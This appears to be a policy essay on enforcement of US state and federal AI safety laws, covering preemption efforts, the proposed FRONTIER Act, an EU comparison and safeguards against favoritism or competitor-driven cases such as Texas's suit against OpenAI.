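Courts can correct unsound enforcement more easily than favoritism. A court can throw out an unsound case, even if it does so late, after the target has paid its lawyers, but no court will order an attorney general to bring a case that the office has dropped for a friend. That is a reason to keep more than one enforcer, so that another can bring the dropped case, and to give targets quicker relief from bad subpoenas.

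### Federal preemption in December 2026

No federal statute has yet displaced the states' AI safety laws. The main attempts to override them have come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, had the Justice Department form the AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole job is to fight state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant program.

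The order cannot repeal a state law. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department would first have to identify a law, the Justice Department would then have to sue, and a judge would have to block it. Commerce was due to publish its list of onerous laws by March 11, 2026, but had not done so when the Justice Department went to court in April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

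That first case concerned a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide things like mortgages and job applications. xAI sued on April 9, and two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit. It argued from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection rather than preemption, saying that the law made companies prevent unintended racial disparities but allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission still proposed a policy statement under which federal law would partly override laws like the one Colorado had replaced, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the commission that it had no power to preempt state law.

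In August the department filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake sexual images, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban while the case continues, noting that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*. Neither the Colorado law nor the Minnesota law is one of the three frontier safety statutes.

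Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a ban on state AI laws, as Weaver and colleagues record. But attorneys general do not oppose federal rules as such. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress for a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

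Two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have come closest to writing such a rule. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June 2026 draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock thought its safety rules were the best yet proposed, but that such broad preemption would make the bill harmful overall. Their later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Consumer protection law and laws protecting minors would survive, so the states' suits against OpenAI could mostly continue.

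On November 19 Trahan went further and called for a federal "floor" that would leave stricter state laws in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the idea's chances there, but someone would have to decide which state laws are stricter.

### What the bill would change

The FRONTIER Act would set a single federal rule with many enforcers. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Only three attorneys general can currently enforce a frontier safety statute. Under the bill, a company could take a complaint about a competitor to any state that had opted in, and a violation lasting 30 days could cost the competitor up to $30 million. The bill would therefore make it harder to protect a violator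 from enforcement, but it would also make complaints a more powerful weapon against rivals.

The Justice Department's recent record is the best argument against leaving enforcement to the federal government alone. The department sided with xAI three times in about four months. After its Colorado and Minnesota filings, it asked a court in June to dismiss a suit by the NAACP, a civil rights group, over pollution from an xAI data center (Moon 2026, *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*).

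The administration's support for xAI may have an innocent explanation. The administration opposes diversity rules and most state regulation of AI, so it would probably have backed any company that sued over the Colorado law, and xAI was the one that did. It also wants more data centers. A better test would be whether the department helps an out-of-favor developer in a similar case. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but it has supported state safety laws and has not sued to overturn them.

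The department's organization is another concern, because the same few people would handle both its AI cases and its communication with the White House on AI policy. In November it created another AI task force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. The new group will coordinate the department's AI prosecutions and civil suits, and it will also handle most of the department's dealings with the Super Intelligence Force at the White House.

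The bill does have a safeguard against the kind of federal action taken against Anthropic. Bullock criticized the June export-control order because officials used powers that Congress had not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could request a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy of the order.

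Officials could still get around this by citing another danger, such as a supplier's unreliability, which was the Pentagon's reason for excluding Anthropic. Requiring written reasons is still useful. Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's claims because Emil Michael had put them in a memorandum.

### The European comparison

The European Union has a single enforcer for makers of general-purpose AI models: the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises them under the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's reported revenue rate of $65 billion a year, the maximum would be almost $2 billion. The EU also treats a model as potentially dangerous at a tenth of the computing threshold that the American states use. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that seemingly small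 disagreements over definitions and scope can block legislation.

American officials and companies complain that the EU singles out American firms. In April 2025, when the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under its digital competition law, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, accused it of trying to "handicap successful American businesses". The Commission also runs the AI Office, although that office did not bring these cases.

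Counting American targets can't show whether enforcement is biased against American companies, because most of the leading developers are American. If eight of ten covered companies were American and the office picked three at random, all three would be American 47 percent of the time. It would be useful to compare how the office treated an American company with how it treated a European one, such as France's Mistral, or a Chinese one that had done the same thing.

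The EU's procedures make such a comparison somewhat easier. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint with the AI Office, which must state the facts and the provisions they think the developer broke. The Commission has also said that developers that do not sign its voluntary code of practice, as Meta declined to do in 2025, can expect more requests for information. Meta could fairly object that there should be no penalty for declining to sign a voluntary code, but the criterion applies to companies from any country.

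Having one enforcer still leaves the EU vulnerable to pressure on that enforcer. If the Commission went easy on American developers to avoid a trade dispute, no national regulator could enforce the same duties in its place.

### Who asked for the case, and who paid

Offices could require anyone who requests an investigation to declare whether they compete with the target, have a financial stake in its success or failure, or represent someone who does. The US Supreme Court has a similar rule for outside groups that file briefs, which must disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any part and who paid for it. If offices also had to include the declaration with their first demand, Google would have learned about the film studios from Jim Hood rather than from a file's properties.

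Requiring complainants to identify themselves would stop hidden complaints but not self-interested ones, and it could frighten off good sources. The rule should therefore cover only competitors, investors and their lawyers, so that an engineer at the target, or a customer that depends on it, can stay anonymous. A competitor might still hide behind a nonprofit. Demanding the nonprofit's donor list would raise the same problem as New Jersey's subpoena for donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, but an enforcement office could instead ask only whether a competitor of the target had paid for the complaint.

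Recusal is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a West Virginia judge should have stepped aside from a coal company's appeal after its chief executive spent $3 million to help elect him. The ruling covers only judges, but a similar rule for attorneys general would transfer a case involving a large donor to a career lawyer or another state.

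A company could abuse this rule to disqualify its toughest opponent by buying advertisements for her, which she cannot refuse. The rule should therefore apply only when the decision would help the donor, either by dropping a case against it or by opening one against its competitor. It would also need a limit on which gifts count. Most of the big AI companies have given to the parties' attorney general associations, so counting those gifts could disqualify nearly every attorney general in the country. The Delaware spending shows how hard it is to set that limit, since Anthropic's money reached the race, if at all, through two other organizations.

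Regulators have also tried restricting donors. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission has barred investment advisers from collecting fees from a public pension fund for two years after they give more than a small sum to an official who influences the fund's choice of advisers. This rule would be hard to copy in AI safety law, because a company that profits from a competitor's trouble gets the money from customers, so the state has no fee to withhold.

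Several states limit the fees of outside lawyers who are paid by results, which weakens the lawyers' incentive to pick rich defendants. Florida's scale starts at 25 percent of the first $10 million recovered and falls to 5 percent of anything above $25 million, so lawyers who recovered $100 million would earn $8.5 million instead of the $25 million they would get at a flat 25 percent. In 2007 President George W. Bush banned federal agencies from paying outside lawyers by results. In 2010, in a case against makers of lead paint, California's supreme court allowed such pay if government lawyers kept control.

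Under strict limits on hiring outside lawyers, small offices would lose some of their best cases, because few have the staff to fight a company like OpenAI on their own. Fee caps seem better than a ban because they reduce the lawyers' financial incentive while still letting offices hire them. Fee caps don't stop a competitor from offering to pay the lawyers itself, so a state would have to prohibit that separately.

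### How an office chooses and closes cases

Publishing an enforcement office's priorities makes it easier to notice a case that does not fit them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority publishes the principles it uses to decide what to pursue, including the likely effect on consumers and whether another body is better placed to act. An attorney general could announce that incidents involving deaths come first, then harm to children, then false safety claims. However, companies also learn from published priorities which violations an office is likely to ignore, and priorities can be so broad that they justify any choice.

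Written reasons for closing a case make it harder for a regulator to drop the case quietly as a favor to a firm. When the European Commission rejects a formal antitrust complaint, it must tell the complainant why, and the complainant can challenge the decision in court. The Federal Trade Commission's staff sometimes publish letters explaining why they closed a consumer protection inquiry.

Publishing reasons takes time and can link an innocent company to an accusation, so a state could require publication only when the investigation is already public. For incidents that developers report in confidence, the office could send its reasons to the state auditor or a legislative committee, which could compare how it treated each company. Only a handful of large developers are covered, so this would take little work. Written reasons do more than the other proposals to address the abuse that courts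 are least able to correct.

When state attorneys general from both parties act together, it is harder for one party's patron to direct a case. Bipartisan coalitions produced both the 42-state subpoena to OpenAI and Meta's settlement over Facebook and Instagram. Such coalitions are slow, however, and any member can still sue alone. They could also favor some companies over others. A bipartisan AI task force led by the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah announced OpenAI and Microsoft as partners, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*. The task force intends to develop basic safeguards for the industry, and companies that help write them could favor safeguards they already meet. The partnership did not protect OpenAI from the subpoena, though.

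Independent audits would give every large developer a comparable record. Illinois will require them annually from 2028. An attorney general who sued one company over a failing but ignored the same failing in another company's audit would have to explain the difference. A careful company could also use a good audit to answer a competitor's accusation.

How easily enforcement can be misused depends heavily on the auditors. Bullock warns that Illinois sets vague standards and lets developers hire and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. Accounting had the same problem. Enron's auditor approved its accounts before the company collapsed in 2001, and Congress then created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The FRONTIER Act would similarly have the Commerce Department license the organizations that assess the largest developers, and a congressional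 watchdog would report each year on their independence. But politicians could also put pressure on the licensing office.

### Duties that an outsider can check

Clear duties leave an enforcement office less room to choose a target for a bad reason, because anyone can see who else broke them. Comparing two dates shows whether a company reported within 72 hours, but lawyers can argue for years about whether its safeguards were "adequate".

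State law currently makes some of the most careful companies the easiest to accuse. A developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes, so the more specific promises it makes, the more it can break. Bullock's example of a developer that promises little is xAI, whose framework describes its precautions briefly and in general terms but, he thinks, still complies with California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum contents for every framework, which would narrow the difference in how much companies promise.

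The bill would also simplify incident reporting. Three of its four reporting triggers do not require harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, whereas the state laws count a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. OpenAI's July intrusion would probably have been reportable under the federal definition, and the states would have had less need to stretch consumer protection law to cover it.

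Companies can meet the letter of a precise rule and miss its purpose, and a precise rule written for today's models may not suit next year's. A sensible law would use dates, numbers and required documents to define the duties that carry automatic penalties, and keep broader standards for cases in which an enforcement office has to persuade a judge.

### Six questions for a new case

Few of these reforms are in force, so for now an observer has to judge each case from the outside. Six questions cover most of what matters:

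1. If the office proved its allegations, would the company have broken the law?
2. Who asked for the case, supplied evidence or paid for it, and what do they gain?
3. Which other companies did the same thing, and what has the office done about them?
4. Was the office already pursuing the subject before the interested party appeared?
5. Do the demands fit the alleged harm, or do they mainly help a competitor?
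6. Who can check the office's decision?

Texas's October 2026 suit against OpenAI is a good case for testing these rules. The allegations would amount to a violation if Texas proved them, because they describe ordinary consumer deception.

Elon Musk was helping to fund Ken Paxton's Senate campaign, but no public evidence shows that Musk asked for the suit. It may well have started with the outside lawyer who works for both Texas and Florida.

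Texas is weakest on the comparison with other companies, because it took no action over the sexualized images that people made with Musk's Grok.

Paxton was pursuing child safety long before he sued OpenAI, which suggests a genuine interest in the subject. But in 2023 he announced his investigation of Media Matters on the same day that Musk's company sued the group.

The demand that OpenAI keep minors off ChatGPT fits the alleged harm, but the demand for a court-appointed evaluator to approve every new model goes much further. It would cover products that have little to do with children, and it could delay OpenAI's releases while its competitors, including Musk's company, faced no such check.

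A Texas judge will have to approve either demand. Paxton gave up his office to run for the Senate, so a new attorney general will take over in January 2027 and can continue the suit, narrow it or drop it. Keeping the claims about children, dropping the evaluator and opening an inquiry into Grok would remove most of the grounds for suspicion.
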